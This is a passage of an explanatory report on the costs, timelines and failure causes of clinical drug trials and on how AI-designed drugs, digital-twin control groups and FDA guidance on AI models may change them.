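| Sertkaya and colleagues | Model of an average drug | 11% | | $879 million |
| Wouters and colleagues | 63 approved 2009–2018 | 10.5% | $1,142 million | $1,559 million |
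| Mulcahy and colleagues | 38 approved in 2019 | 8.1% | $708 million | $1,310 million |

The table gives the corrected figures for Wouters and colleagues, whose original median was $985 million. JAMA announced the correction in *Error in Data in Study of Estimated Cost of Bringing a Drug* (2022), after one of the study's sources for trial success rates was itself corrected. An error in a few percentages moved the median by about $156 million, which shows how sensitive these totals are to the assumed failure rates.

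The gap between median and mean comes from a few expensive drugs. When Mulcahy and colleagues excluded two of their 38 drugs, the mean fell from $1.31 billion to $950 million. One was a cancer drug that its company had tested in many conditions at once, and the other was an osteoporosis drug with unusually large trials. The median is therefore a better guide to the cost of a typical drug, while the mean is more useful for estimating what an industry must spend to produce a given number of drugs.

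In the data from Mulcahy and colleagues, the median direct cost was $150 million. Including the cost of capital raised it to $193 million, and including failures as well raised it to $708 million, so failures added much more than capital did. Capital adds less here than in the model by Sertkaya and colleagues, partly because Mulcahy and colleagues used a lower cost-of-capital rate. It probably also adds less because they spread all research spending over patient-months. This treats early laboratory work as if it happened during the trials, which leaves less time for the cost of capital to build up.

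For the same reason, the RAND method cannot give a preclinical share. *R&D Costs of New Medicines*, a review by Simoens and Huys (2021), reports that clinical development accounts for 50% to 58% of the cost per new medicine in studies that split the total. The 53% from Sertkaya and colleagues falls inside that range, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because researchers in this field borrow ratios from one another, as Sertkaya and Berger did from DiMasi and colleagues.

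### How long each stage takes

The split in time depends less on accounting than the split in cost does. Phases overlap, because a company can begin Phase 2 as soon as the drug looks safe in early Phase 1 results, so adding up the phases' lengths would overstate the total time.

| Stage | Average length | Time until the next stage starts |
|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 31.2 months | 31.2 months |
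| Phase 1 | 27.8 months | 16.6 months |
| Phase 2 | 34.0 months | 27.2 months |
| Phase 3 | 38.0 months | 25.9 months |
| FDA review | 16.2 months | 16.2 months |

The last column adds up to 117 months, or 9.8 years. Preclinical work takes 27% of that. The other 73%, a little over seven years, comes after the first human dose, so a company would still wait that long for approval even if preclinical work were instant. Enrollment takes up a large part of that time.

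These are rough averages. Sertkaya and Berger estimated the overlaps by scaling them from ratios in the study by DiMasi and colleagues, which found a longer clinical stage, with 81 months between the first human dose and the application, compared with 70 here. Sertkaya and Berger also use the same 31.2 months of preclinical work for every disease. The 16.2 months of FDA review include time the company spends answering the agency's questions.

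IQVIA reports a median development time of 10 years for 2025. If that includes preclinical work, it nearly matches the model. If it starts at the first human dose, development now takes almost three years longer than in the model, and preclinical work takes up an even smaller share of the total time.

### Differences between diseases

Sertkaya and colleagues also ran the model for 13 areas of medicine. The expected capitalized cost ranges from $379 million for drugs against infections to $1,756 million for drugs for pain and anesthesia.

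| Area | People per Phase 3 trial | Cost per person in Phase 3 | Chance of approval from the start of preclinical work | Expected capitalized cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections | 575 | $30,001 | 15.5% | $379 million |
| Skin | 568 | $48,587 | 8.5% | $683 million |
| Lungs and airways | 516 | $46,764 | 8.6% | $686 million |
| Heart and circulation | 1,151 | $33,084 | 7.1% | $890 million |
| Brain and nerves | 529 | $39,612 | 6.7% | $895 million |
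| Eyes | 876 | $79,933 | 13.9% | $1,192 million |
| Cancer | 293 | $93,145 | 4.1% | $1,209 million |
| Pain and anesthesia | 1,209 | $60,751 | 8.5% | $1,756 million |
| All areas | 630 | $53,180 | 8.5% | $879 million |

This contrast is consistent with self-reported endpoints making trials more expensive. A laboratory test can often show whether an infection has cleared, but only patients can report how much pain they have. Unreliable scores and a large placebo response force sponsors to enroll more people. Pain trials have the largest Phase 3 enrollment of the 13 areas, about twice the average.

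However, the cost figures cannot establish that explanation, and some of the gap has nothing to do with trials. Rebuilding the pain estimate from the model's inputs shows why it is $877 million above the average. About $360 million comes from more expensive trials in Phases 1 to 3. About $310 million is preclinical spending, but the model simply sets this at 44.6% of clinical spending, so it isn't evidence that pain drugs cost more to design. About $230 million comes from a longer FDA review, 31.7 months instead of 16.2, which ties up all the earlier spending for longer. Lower Phase 4 costs offset about $20 million.

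The model also uses the same success rates (transition probabilities) for pain as for all areas combined, because Sertkaya and Berger had no separate figures for pain. The true cost would be higher than the estimated $1,756 million if noisy endpoints often cause good pain drugs to fail, and lower if pain drugs succeed more often than average. The 95% confidence interval is already wide, at $649 million to $3,172 million.

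Other areas fit the explanation poorly. Trials for skin, brain and nerve diseases often depend on ratings by patients or clinicians, but in Phase 3 they are smaller than average, and their costs are average or below. Many heart trials count heart attacks and deaths, yet heart trials are nearly as large as pain trials, probably because such events are rare. Cancer drugs are expensive mainly because so few of them succeed. Pain trials may also be large for reasons unrelated to measurement, such as regulators wanting safety data on drugs that many people will take.

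A better test would compare trials of the same drug that used different endpoints, or pain trials whose questionnaires differed in reliability. Averages for whole areas of medicine are also affected by too many other differences between drugs, patients and regulators.

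## Why drugs fail in trials, and what better molecules could change

In the cost model, doubling the Phase 2 success rate saves almost as much as getting all preclinical work for free. An AI that designs better molecules could raise that rate only if drugs fail because of their chemistry or because they act on the wrong target. Most company programs seem to end for these reasons. But the reason organizers give most often for stopping a trial early is that too few people joined.

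### Failed programs and stopped trials

*Trends in clinical success rates and therapeutic focus* (Dowden and Munro, 2019) attributes 79% of clinical failures between 2016 and 2018 to safety or efficacy, meaning the drug harmed people or did not help them enough. Changes in company strategy caused another 13% and commercial reasons 7%. Operational or technical problems, which presumably include trouble with recruitment, caused only 1%. These proportions barely changed over the three years.

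An older study of late-stage failures, *Failure of investigational drugs in late-stage clinical development* (2016), found something similar. It covers 640 new drugs that entered pivotal trials (those meant to support approval) between 1998 and 2008. Of the 344 that failed, 57% failed because they did not work well enough, 17% because of safety problems and 22% for commercial reasons.

Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied single trials instead of whole programs in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*. Organizers who stop a trial early can enter a short reason in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry. The researchers trained a language model on several thousand hand-sorted reasons, then used it to sort the reasons for 28,561 stopped trials. Poor enrollment accounted for 36.7%. Doubts about whether the drug worked accounted for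 7.6% and safety for 3.4%, or about 11% together, although the paper's discussion puts the combined figure at 12.7%. An earlier team had sorted about 3,100 stopped trials by hand and found nearly the same split, with 33.7% stopping for poor enrollment and 10.8% for a clearly negative result.

These figures are consistent with the 79%, because most trials of drugs that don't work run to their planned end, and the company gives up on the drug after seeing the results. According to Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, only 7.9% of trials stop early. That is about 79 of every 1,000, including 29 stopped for poor enrollment and nine for efficacy or safety.

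A program also contains several trials. In Sertkaya and Berger's model, a successful drug goes through about six before approval. Suppose one trial closes because its hospitals cannot find patients, and the company opens a replacement elsewhere. Later, a Phase 2 trial finishes and shows no benefit, and the company drops the drug. A researcher counting stopped trials would record one stop for poor enrollment, while a researcher counting programs would record one failure for efficacy. The registry also includes many trials run by universities and hospitals, which often have no commercial program to end.

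The typed reasons are not fully reliable either. The registry limits them to 160 characters, and *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database*, which also sorted reasons by hand, abandoned its attempt to separate efficacy from safety because organizers often mentioned both as part of one overall judgment.

Razuvayevskaya and colleagues suspect that when a trial is reported as stopped for "poor enrollment," the real reason is sometimes lost confidence in the drug. Their evidence comes from genetics. If people born with an unusual version of a gene have a higher or lower risk of a disease, a drug that acts on that gene's protein has a better chance of treating it. Trials that stopped because the drug seemed not to work had this genetic support less often than other trials (odds ratio 0.61). Trials that stopped because of the COVID-19 pandemic had it as often as other trials.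 This is expected, since the pandemic had nothing to do with the quality of the drugs.

Trials that stopped for poor enrollment also had less genetic support, unlike those stopped by the pandemic, which suggests that poor enrollment is not always unrelated to the drug. A sponsor who sees weak results elsewhere may stop paying for recruitment and then accurately report that enrollment was slow. Doctors may also be reluctant to send patients to a trial of an unconvincing idea, so the idea itself causes a real enrollment problem. Nobody knows how much of the 36.7% either explanation covers.

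### Efficacy failures that may be failures of conduct

The label "efficacy" can be just as misleading. A count of failed trials would list the HIV-prevention pill as ineffective in women twice, for FEM-PrEP and VOICE, although it protected women who took it. Dowden and Munro's 79% does not separate drugs that did nothing from drugs that participants did not take or drugs whose benefit was hidden by a noisy questionnaire or a large placebo response.

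Some algebra shows how far the overall success rate could mislead. Let p be the share of Phase 2 drugs that truly work and w the power of the trials. A trial of a useless drug still gives a significant result in the drug's favor 2.5% of the time. So

success rate = p × w + 0.025 × (1 − p)

Sertkaya and Berger put the Phase 2 success rate at 35.9%. For a given w, the equation gives p, and the share of failed drugs that actually worked is p × (1 − w) / (1 − 0.359). The three values of w below come from the running example, with 175 people per group.

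| What happens in the trials | Power | Drugs that truly work | Failed drugs that truly work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full adherence, perfectly reliable scores | 80% | 43% | 13% |
| Questionnaire reliability of 0.7 | 65% | 53% | 29% |
| 70% adherence | 50% | 70% | 55% |

All three rows produce the same success rate, so that rate doesn't show which row is closest to the truth. The 13% comes from ordinary bad luck in a trial with 80% power, and conduct could account for the rest. The 55% is an extreme case because it assumes that every sponsor ignored missed doses when planning the trial, whereas many enroll extra people to allow for them. Companies also drop drugs after Phase 2 for reasons unrelated to the result.

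Better evidence would have to come from inside the trials. If a drug does nothing even though blood tests show it was in participants' bodies, missed doses are not the explanation. Researchers can also check whether the drug reached its target and changed what the target does. If it did and patients got no better, the target was probably wrong. Companies such as AstraZeneca now try to confirm that a drug acts as intended before they start large trials, according to Dowden and Munro.

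To check whether noisy endpoints or placebo responses are masking a drug's effect, the sponsor can add a third group that receives a drug already known to work. If that drug also fails to beat the placebo, the trial could not have detected a good new drug either. The albuterol study described earlier would have failed this check if it had relied on patients' ratings alone.

Some failures are clear enough without such checks. Between 2003 and 2021, more than 12,000 cancer patients joined trials of drugs that block a growth-factor receptor called IGF-1R. Jentzsch, Osipenko and colleagues (2023), in *Costs and causes of oncology drug attrition*, counted 16 of these drugs and 183 trials, at a cost of $1.6 billion to $2.3 billion. None of the drugs won approval for cancer. Missed doses seem unlikely to explain the failure of 16 drugs in so many kinds of tumor. The animal tests used to justify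 the trials gave mixed results and poorly resembled the treatment of advanced cancer in people. Jentzsch and colleagues call for better evidence about targets and better preclinical models, both of which an AI without models of people could work on.

The genetic results also suggest that biology accounts for a large part of the efficacy failures. Missed doses and unreliable scores should make trials fail about as often for drugs with genetic support as for drugs without it. If they caused most of the negative results, the trials that stopped for lack of efficacy would have had nearly as much genetic support as the others. This evidence is indirect and does not show what percentage of the failures biology caused. It also comes from trials that stopped early, where the lack of efficacy may have been clearer than in trials that ran to the end and narrowly missed.

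### How AI-designed drugs have done

Companies have been testing drugs that AI helped to discover, so we can now partly measure how better molecules affect success rates. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares small companies whose programs used AI with companies of similar size whose programs did not. Over the most recent three years, 75% of the AI programs succeeded in Phase 1, well above the rate for the other programs. In Phase 2, the AI programs did about as well as the others. Too few have completed Phase 3 for a comparison.

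The pattern fits how the companies use AI. Most of the programs used it to design a molecule against a known target, and fewer used it to find a new one. A better-designed molecule should do well on safety in Phase 1, but it will still fail in Phase 2 if it targets the wrong protein.

Roland cautions that the group is small, because IQVIA counted only programs whose use of AI it could verify, and that success rates for the industry as a whole have not changed. Phase 1 success can also mean different things. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) reports that the industry's Phase 1 success rate fell from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40%, partly because companies now enroll patients in Phase 1 and look for early signs of benefit, which lets them drop weak drugs sooner. A company that tests only safety in Phase 1 will pass more drugs without having better ones,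 so the AI companies' advantage could partly come from how they design their Phase 1 trials. Their Phase 2 results equal the industry's, which is evidence that they aren't simply passing weak drugs along, since those drugs would have failed there.

Citeline puts the average chance of success at 47.3% in Phase 1, 28.0% in Phase 2, 55.0% in Phase 3 and 91.8% at regulatory review. Together, these rates give a drug entering Phase 1 a 6.7% chance of approval. Raising only the Phase 1 rate to 75% would lift that to 10.6%, though this is a rough estimate because the two databases may define success differently.

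Higher Phase 1 success saves less money than the change in odds suggests. In Sertkaya and Berger's model, raising Phase 1 success from 60.2% to 75% would cut the expected capitalized cost by about $92 million, or 10%, while doubling Phase 2 success would cut it by 36%. So far, the AI programs have improved success in Phase 1, where it saves less money.

### Could better drugs cut trials to a year?

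Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that AI will eventually do much more than this. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he argues that trials are slow largely because researchers must carefully evaluate drugs that "barely work or ambiguously work". The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to weigh the benefit against the harm. Drugs that work very well move faster. Regulators cleared the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. He therefore considers about a year from start to finish realistic for a very good drug. He adds that better laboratory and animal models could reduce how many trials researchers have to repeat.

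Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded a project to make clinical trials faster and cheaper, argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that Amodei wrongly assumes that raising a trial's chance of success will also speed it up. The chance of success depends on the drug, she writes, while speed depends on recruitment, regulation and how long a disease takes to change.

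Her essay responds to an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and attributes the one-year figure to Amodei's remarks there. In the transcript, Patel supposes a year, while Amodei says that trials will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". The misattribution matters little, since Amodei had already given the figure in his own essay. He also told Patel that he worried about the approval process, which he expects to get "jammed up" when AI produces more drugs than regulators can handle. He would like lighter rules for drugs whose benefits are obvious. Teslo wants regulatory reform too, so they disagree mainly about how much a better drug can do without it.

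The sample-size formula supports Amodei on one point, because a drug with a larger effect can be tested on fewer people. If AI could double the effect of the drug in the running example from 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, the trial would need 44 people per group instead of 175. At the pace of the typical British trial, enrolling 88 people instead of 350 would take between five and six months instead of 22. If blood pressure responds within 12 weeks, the whole trial could finish in about eight months. The size of a drug's effect therefore influences both the success and the speed of a trial, which Teslo treats as separate.

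A stronger drug also makes participants' behavior less expensive.

| People needed per group | Effect of 0.3 | Effect of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Full adherence, perfectly reliable scores | 175 | 44 |
| 70% adherence | 356 | 89 |
| 70% adherence and reliability of 0.7 | 509 | 128 |

Missed doses still double the size of the trial, but doubling 44 adds far fewer people than doubling 175. The stronger drug with careless participants and a mediocre questionnaire needs fewer people than the weaker drug with perfect participants and a perfect questionnaire. A chemist, or an AI that knows only chemistry and biology, can therefore offset much of the effect of human behavior on a trial by finding a stronger drug, without understanding the behavior. It is unclear how often a drug twice as strong is possible. The blood-pressure drug, for example, would have to lower pressure by 6 mmHg instead of 3. If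 good treatments already exist, the new drug must beat them, and its advantage may be small even if it is excellent.

Eight months is also the length of one trial, and in the cost model the whole clinical stage, up to the application for approval, takes about 70 months. To fit this into a year, a company would have to merge the phases or run them almost at the same time, as vaccine makers did during the pandemic.

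### How many people must take the drug for safety

A trial with 44 people on the drug can prove a large benefit, but it provides little evidence about rare harm. If a side effect affects one person in 500, the chance of seeing at least one case among n people is 1 − (499/500)ⁿ.

| People who take the drug | Chance of seeing at least one case |
|---|---|
| 44 | 8% |
| 175 | 30% |
| 1,500 | 95% |

For medicines that people take long-term for conditions that are not life-threatening, an ICH guideline calls for about 1,500 people to have taken the drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. Making the drug more effective does not change these numbers. The sponsor of a new blood-pressure drug therefore has to follow some participants for a full year after they enroll, which uses up Amodei's year before the regulator starts reviewing the application.

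Sponsors can recruit that many people quickly by paying for more sites. At 0.95 participants per site per month, enrolling 1,500 people in six months would take about 260 sites instead of 17. The year of treatment still cannot be shortened.

Regulators accept less safety data for drugs against deadly diseases, where patients will tolerate more risk. Amodei's timetable is most plausible for these drugs, provided they have a large effect that appears quickly. It is least plausible for mild or slow diseases, where healthy people take a pill for decades to prevent something that may never happen.

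### Osteoporosis and the long wait for fractures

Teslo's best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, mostly in women after menopause. It has an unusually good animal model: when researchers remove a rat's ovaries, the rat loses bone much as women do after menopause, and a drug that protects the rat will usually protect a woman. According to Teslo, 83.7% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Even so, companies are not investing heavily in osteoporosis, and only two candidates are in late-stage development. This suggests that drug development lacks more than good candidates.

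Teslo blames the endpoint, because trials have had to show that the drug prevents fractures, which are uncommon even in women at high risk. Phase 3 trials typically enroll 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years, and cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

A calculation with invented but plausible rates shows how much a better drug would help. Suppose 2% of untreated women in a trial would break a hip within three years, and the trial needs 80% power.

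| Comparison | Hip fractures, comparison group | Hip fractures, new drug | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug prevents 40%, against placebo | 2% | 1.2% | 3,860 |
| New drug prevents 80%, against placebo | 2% | 0.4% | 720 |
| New drug prevents 80%, against an existing drug that prevents 50% | 1% | 0.4% | 3,030 |

Doubling a drug's benefit cuts the number of women needed for a placebo-controlled trial by about four fifths. But doctors already have drugs that prevent fractures, so it would be hard to justify giving women at high risk a placebo for three years. A trial comparing even an excellent new drug with an existing one needs about 6,000 women. In both kinds of trial, researchers still have to wait three years for fractures to happen. Some fractures also depend on how often women fall, which no bone drug controls.

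The usual way to avoid measuring the outcome patients care about is to use a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory or imaging measure that regulators accept in its place. In Healio's *Endpoints beyond fracture promise to facilitate shorter trials, new osteoporosis research* (2021), a researcher named Khosla complains that osteoporosis is the exception among chronic diseases, because its drugs must be shown to prevent fractures. A company can win approval for a blood-pressure drug without showing that it prevents strokes, and for a diabetes drug by lowering average blood sugar. He traces the stricter rule for osteoporosis to fluoride, which made bones denser in trials but not reliably stronger. If regulators had accepted density as the endpoint, they would have approved fluoride even though it made women no safer.

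That rule changed in December, when the FDA (2025) accepted hip bone density, measured by a low-dose X-ray scan, as a surrogate endpoint for trials in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. The researchers who made the case had pooled 52 randomized trials with 160,000 patients, according to Femtech Insider's *FDA Qualifies Bone Mineral Density as Surrogate Endpoint for Osteoporosis Drug Trials* (2026). It took them 12 years. Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* calls this the first and only surrogate for pivotal trials to pass through the FDA program set up for the purpose. Teslo says the delay had practical rather than scientific causes: the data were scattered among companies, nobody had much reason to pay for work that every competitor could then use, and the FDA's process was long and opaque.

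Bone density varies along a scale, as blood pressure does, so a trial that measures it needs hundreds of people rather than thousands. Falls don't affect the measurement, although women still have to take the drug. But the measure the FDA qualified is the change in density after 24 months, according to epocrates' *FDA qualifies hip bone density as surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis drug trials* (2026). Even with the larger effect, and only 88 women to enroll, the trial would last about 29 months. A better surrogate might shorten that, and an AI trained on biology could help look for one. The FDA would still want evidence from many trials that a change in the new measure predicts fewer fractures, and researchers can get that evidence only by counting fractures.

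Slow endpoints also influence which drugs companies try to develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that private companies invested 112% more in blood cancers, where the FDA accepted quick surrogate endpoints for about 92% of approvals, than in solid tumors, where it accepted them for about half. The study estimated that bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. Teslo expects that if AI makes drug candidates cheap but trials stay slow, money will go to diseases with fast endpoints and little will go to aging, where the endpoint is decades away. Amodei sees the same obstacle and hopes for reliable biological markers of aging.

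### Learning from trials that fail

Teslo also argues that AI systems for drug discovery need data from people to predict whether a drug will help people, and only trials provide it. Most of these systems learn from cells and animals, which predict human results imperfectly. She therefore wants more small early trials, run faster. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator, while trials in the United States also require an application to the FDA. People in the industry told her informally that the Australian route is about twice as fast.

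The quality of the data matters as well as the amount. Of the 344 late-stage failures in *Failure of investigational drugs in late-stage clinical development*, only 138 (40%) had their pivotal results published in a scientific journal, so an AI that learned from journals would see successes much more often than failures. Some of the failures it did see would mislead it. If participants skipped doses and the sponsor recorded a lack of efficacy, the system would learn that a good target was a bad one. It could avoid that mistake without a theory of why people skip doses, but it would need blood tests showing whether participants took the drug, and many trials don't do them.

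## Which trial tasks need a model of human behavior

Behavior affects how many people a trial needs, how long it takes and what its results mean. But investigators can run a trial without understanding the behavior it depends on, so an AI without models of people need not stop at the first human dose. The HIV researchers failed to predict that many women would not take their tablets, yet they still found this out from blood tests. Lenacapavir, an injection given every six months, avoided the problem.

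The table sorts twelve clinical tasks by what they require.

| What the task requires | Task | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily data | Choosing a dose from drug levels | Blood samples and a model of how the body clears the drug |
| Bodily data | Predicting toxicity | Cell and animal tests, laboratory values |
| Bodily data | Finding biomarkers | Scans and blood tests, matched with later illness |
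| Bodily data | Making a long-acting form | Solubility, potency and clearance |
| People or a fixed rule | Randomization | A random list that staff cannot see |
| People or a fixed rule | Consent | A nurse or doctor who explains and listens |
| People or a fixed rule | Analysis plan | Choices that statisticians write down in advance |
| People or a fixed rule | Bounds on missing data | The lowest and highest possible scores |
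| Predictions about people | Recruitment | Who will hear of the trial and agree to join |
| Predictions about people | Retention | Who is likely to leave, and what would keep them |
| Predictions about people | Questionnaire design | What patients will misread or skip |
| Predictions about people | Forecasting the placebo response | How much people will improve without the drug |

Good predictions about people improve recruitment, retention, questionnaires and placebo forecasts. Trial staff already make these predictions, sometimes badly, and could continue to do so. How to classify a few of the other tasks is debatable. For example, searching for a biomarker that predicts stroke requires only bodily data, but searching for a marker of pain has to start from patients' ratings.

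### Choosing a dose from blood levels

In Phase 1, staff give volunteers a measured dose and draw blood at set times over the next day or two. From the falling levels, an analyst calculates the drug's clearance, the volume of blood that the body completely frees of the drug each hour. If someone takes a dose D every T hours and absorbs all of it, the average level in the blood settles at

C = D / (clearance × T)

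Suppose the blood-pressure drug in the running example has a clearance of 10 liters per hour. A daily 24 mg tablet then gives an average level of 24 / (10 × 24) = 0.1 mg per liter, or 100 micrograms per liter.

The analyst also has to know what a given level does. Investigators randomly assign people to several doses, measure the fall in blood pressure and fit a curve that flattens as the level rises:

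fall = M × C / (H + C)

Here M is the largest fall the drug can produce and H is the level that produces half of it. With invented values of 4 mmHg for M and 33 micrograms per liter for H, the curve gives these results:

| Daily dose | Average level (micrograms per liter) | Fall in blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 mg | 50 | 2.4 mmHg |
| 24 mg | 100 | 3.0 mmHg |
| 48 mg | 200 | 3.4 mmHg |

Going from 24 mg to 48 mg doubles everyone's exposure but lowers blood pressure by only another 0.4 mmHg, so the company would probably choose 24 mg. If a Phase 3 participant takes every other tablet, her average drug level will be about 50 and the curve predicts a fall of about 2.4 mmHg, whatever her reason for skipping doses.

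The analyst has to be careful about which data the curve comes from. Outside a research unit, drug levels depend partly on whether people take their tablets, and the Coronary Drug Project showed that people who take their tablets can do better than those who don't, even on a placebo. Assigning doses at random and watching people take them avoids this problem.

Regulators routinely receive predictions of this kind. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) lists models of drug levels and their effects among the uses of AI that companies already submit. Toxicity prediction is also gaining acceptance. According to the National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026), the FDA issued a rule in September that replaces many references to "animal" studies in its regulations with "nonclinical" studies, a term that includes computer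 modeling. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections. The FDA notes in the rule that animal studies may remain important when harm results from interactions between several organs.

### Randomization by a written rule

A computer could randomize the 350 participants by tossing a coin for each. The drug group would usually end up with between 157 and 193 people, an imbalance that hardly matters for the whole trial. But at a clinic with eight participants, seven might get the drug. Statisticians therefore often randomize in blocks. In a block of four, two people get the drug and two get the placebo, and the computer picks one of the six possible orders at random.

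Suppose a trial assigns patients in blocks of four, two to each treatment, and a doctor can tell from side effects who is on the drug. She can work out the fourth assignment in a block from the first three, and the last two if the first two were the same. On average, she can be certain of a third of the assignments before she decides whom to invite, and may choose patients accordingly. To prevent this, statisticians vary the block size at random and keep the assignment list at a central office.

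Somebody had to understand doctors to write that rule, but a program can follow it without knowing why the block sizes vary. Much of the method of clinical trials builds in knowledge about people in this way. Analysts commit to a plan before they see the results because people are tempted to pick the most flattering analysis, and a fixed plan counters that temptation without anyone having to measure it. An AI without models of people could carry out these procedures, but it would be poorly suited to inventing new ones.

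Consent can't easily be turned into a rule, because the nurse has to find out what the patient has understood. Nurses and doctors already do this, so a trial doesn't need an AI for it.

### Forecasting the placebo group

The most developed use of AI to predict participants is the digital twin. According to Move the Needle's *Boehringer Ingelheim and Microsoft explore digital patient twins for drug trials* (2026), this can simply mean a forecast for one patient, made from measurements taken when the patient enters the study. Boehringer Ingelheim and Microsoft announced in October that they would test the idea, starting with lung disease.

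Unlearn.AI, a San Francisco company, has gone furthest with a method called prognostic covariate adjustment, or PROCOVA. It works in four steps.

1. The company trains a model on patients from earlier studies to predict how people fare without the new drug.
2. Staff measure each new participant at the start, and the model predicts that person's outcome on placebo.
3. The trial randomizes everyone as usual.
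4. At the end, the analyst fits the equation outcome = a + b × treatment + c × predicted outcome, where treatment is 1 for the drug and 0 for the placebo. The value of b is the estimated effect of the drug.

A prediction of each person's outcome accounts for some of the variation between people, so the trial can be smaller. If ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, the number of people needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ².

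| Correlation between prediction and outcome | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 175 |
| 0.3 | 159 |
| 0.5 | 131 |
| 0.7 | 89 |

A bad model can't do much damage here. It makes its predictions before anyone is assigned to a group, so they differ between the groups only by chance. If the predictions are useless, c comes out near zero and the analysis is about as precise as it would have been without them. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) describes the prediction as a "super-covariate" and says that randomization still guarantees the trial's validity. In pilots in Alzheimer's disease and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), such predictions have allowed smaller control groups.

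The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has accepted the method for Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials in its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA)*. According to Brandt's *Covariate Adjustment* (2023), the conditions are that the outcome has to be measured along a scale and that the sponsor should justify using the method instead of adjusting for one ordinary measurement. The second condition can be hard to meet. If two blood-pressure readings from the same person have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first reading alone cuts the running example to 89 people per group. A digital twin that raised the correlation to 0.75 would cut it only a little further, to 77.

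How much such a model learns about behavior depends on the outcome it predicts. It can predict blood pressure mostly from age, weight and earlier readings. To predict a pain score on placebo, it has to predict the whole placebo response, including the part that comes from participants' hopes. It never has to separate that part from the rest, and it doesn't learn how to raise anyone's hopes. Still, the pain model is a limited model of human behavior, and a sponsor who wanted to keep such knowledge out of a powerful drug-design system would have to build the pain model separately.

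### Simulated control groups

Some companies want to use the predictions in place of people. *Revolutionizing Clinical Trials* (2025) proposes partly virtual control groups, in which a minimum number of real patients get the placebo and digital twins make up the rest. One reason it gives is that patients may refuse to join a trial if they might be assigned to a control group that offers them little. Medidata (2026), which sells software for trials, says it negotiated a Phase 3 design with the FDA that needs 66% fewer randomized controls because it borrows matched patients from earlier studies. In *Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials*, Bertolini, Fuller and colleagues (2026), all five of whom work at Unlearn, go further and consider trials with no control group, though they grant that these do not give the same quality of evidence as randomized ones.

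Simulating a placebo group requires predicting how participants will behave, including whether they will take other drugs. In SYNCHRONIZE-1, rival weight-loss drugs helped the placebo group lose more weight than the investigators had expected. If the trial had used a simulated placebo group that lost 2.5%, in line with their forecast, the higher dose of survodutide would have appeared to beat the placebo by 10.5 percentage points instead of 7.6, an exaggeration of nearly 40%. The real placebo group showed the effect of the rival drugs without anyone needing to predict it.

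Expectation causes a similar difficulty. Participants in a trial with no control group know they are getting the drug, while the past patients whose data the simulation uses may have been in blinded trials and unsure what they were getting. This difference could account for much of the apparent benefit on a pain score, though it may not matter for a brain scan.

A real, randomized, blinded control group lets investigators do without a model of people, while replacing it with a simulation requires an accurate model of them. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (2026) describes uses ranging from adjusting a randomized comparison to rehearsing whole trials on a computer, and sensibly argues that a model should need stronger evidence the more a decision depends on it. In Fierce Biotech's *How Unlearn is building a scientific intelligence layer for clinical development*, a sponsored interview,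 Unlearn's head of AI calls a fully synthetic control group a long-term possibility and says that today's versions are hybrids.

Other companies simulate both groups to predict whether a drug will work. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that BioinvestGPT, a firm in Copenhagen, gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials in July 2026, before the results were out. Five of the first six were right, including the failure of a muscular dystrophy drug that Novartis's chief executive had expected to sell $5 billion a year. The firm wrongly predicted that pelacarsen, a heart drug, would succeed. Coin tosses would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time, so this record is encouraging but not strong evidence.

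The firm says its platform simulates bodies from DNA sequences, which suggests that a model of biology alone can predict the results of some trials. But none of the six products treats pain or any other condition that only the patient can report.

### What the FDA asks of AI models

The FDA's 2025 guidance covers AI models whose output supports a claim about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, regardless of what the models know about people. It excludes drug discovery, so a company can design molecules with any system it likes. For a model that is covered, the sponsor defines the question and the model's role in answering it, rates the risk, and then plans, carries out, documents and judges the tests that would justify trusting the model.

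The risk rating depends on how much the answer relies on the model and how bad a wrong answer would be. The guidance gives the example of a drug with a life-threatening side effect, for which everyone in earlier trials stayed in the clinic for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants from their laboratory values and other measurements, so that they can go home. The FDA rates the risk as high because nothing else would decide who leaves and a mistake could kill someone. A model that checks how full each vial is gets a medium rating, because staff also measure a sample from every batch.

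The side-effect model can make its predictions without modeling human psychology. But a participant who goes home because of a wrong prediction has to notice the reaction and get help in time, so behavior still affects how much harm the mistake does. The sponsor can manage that risk by calling participants every few hours.

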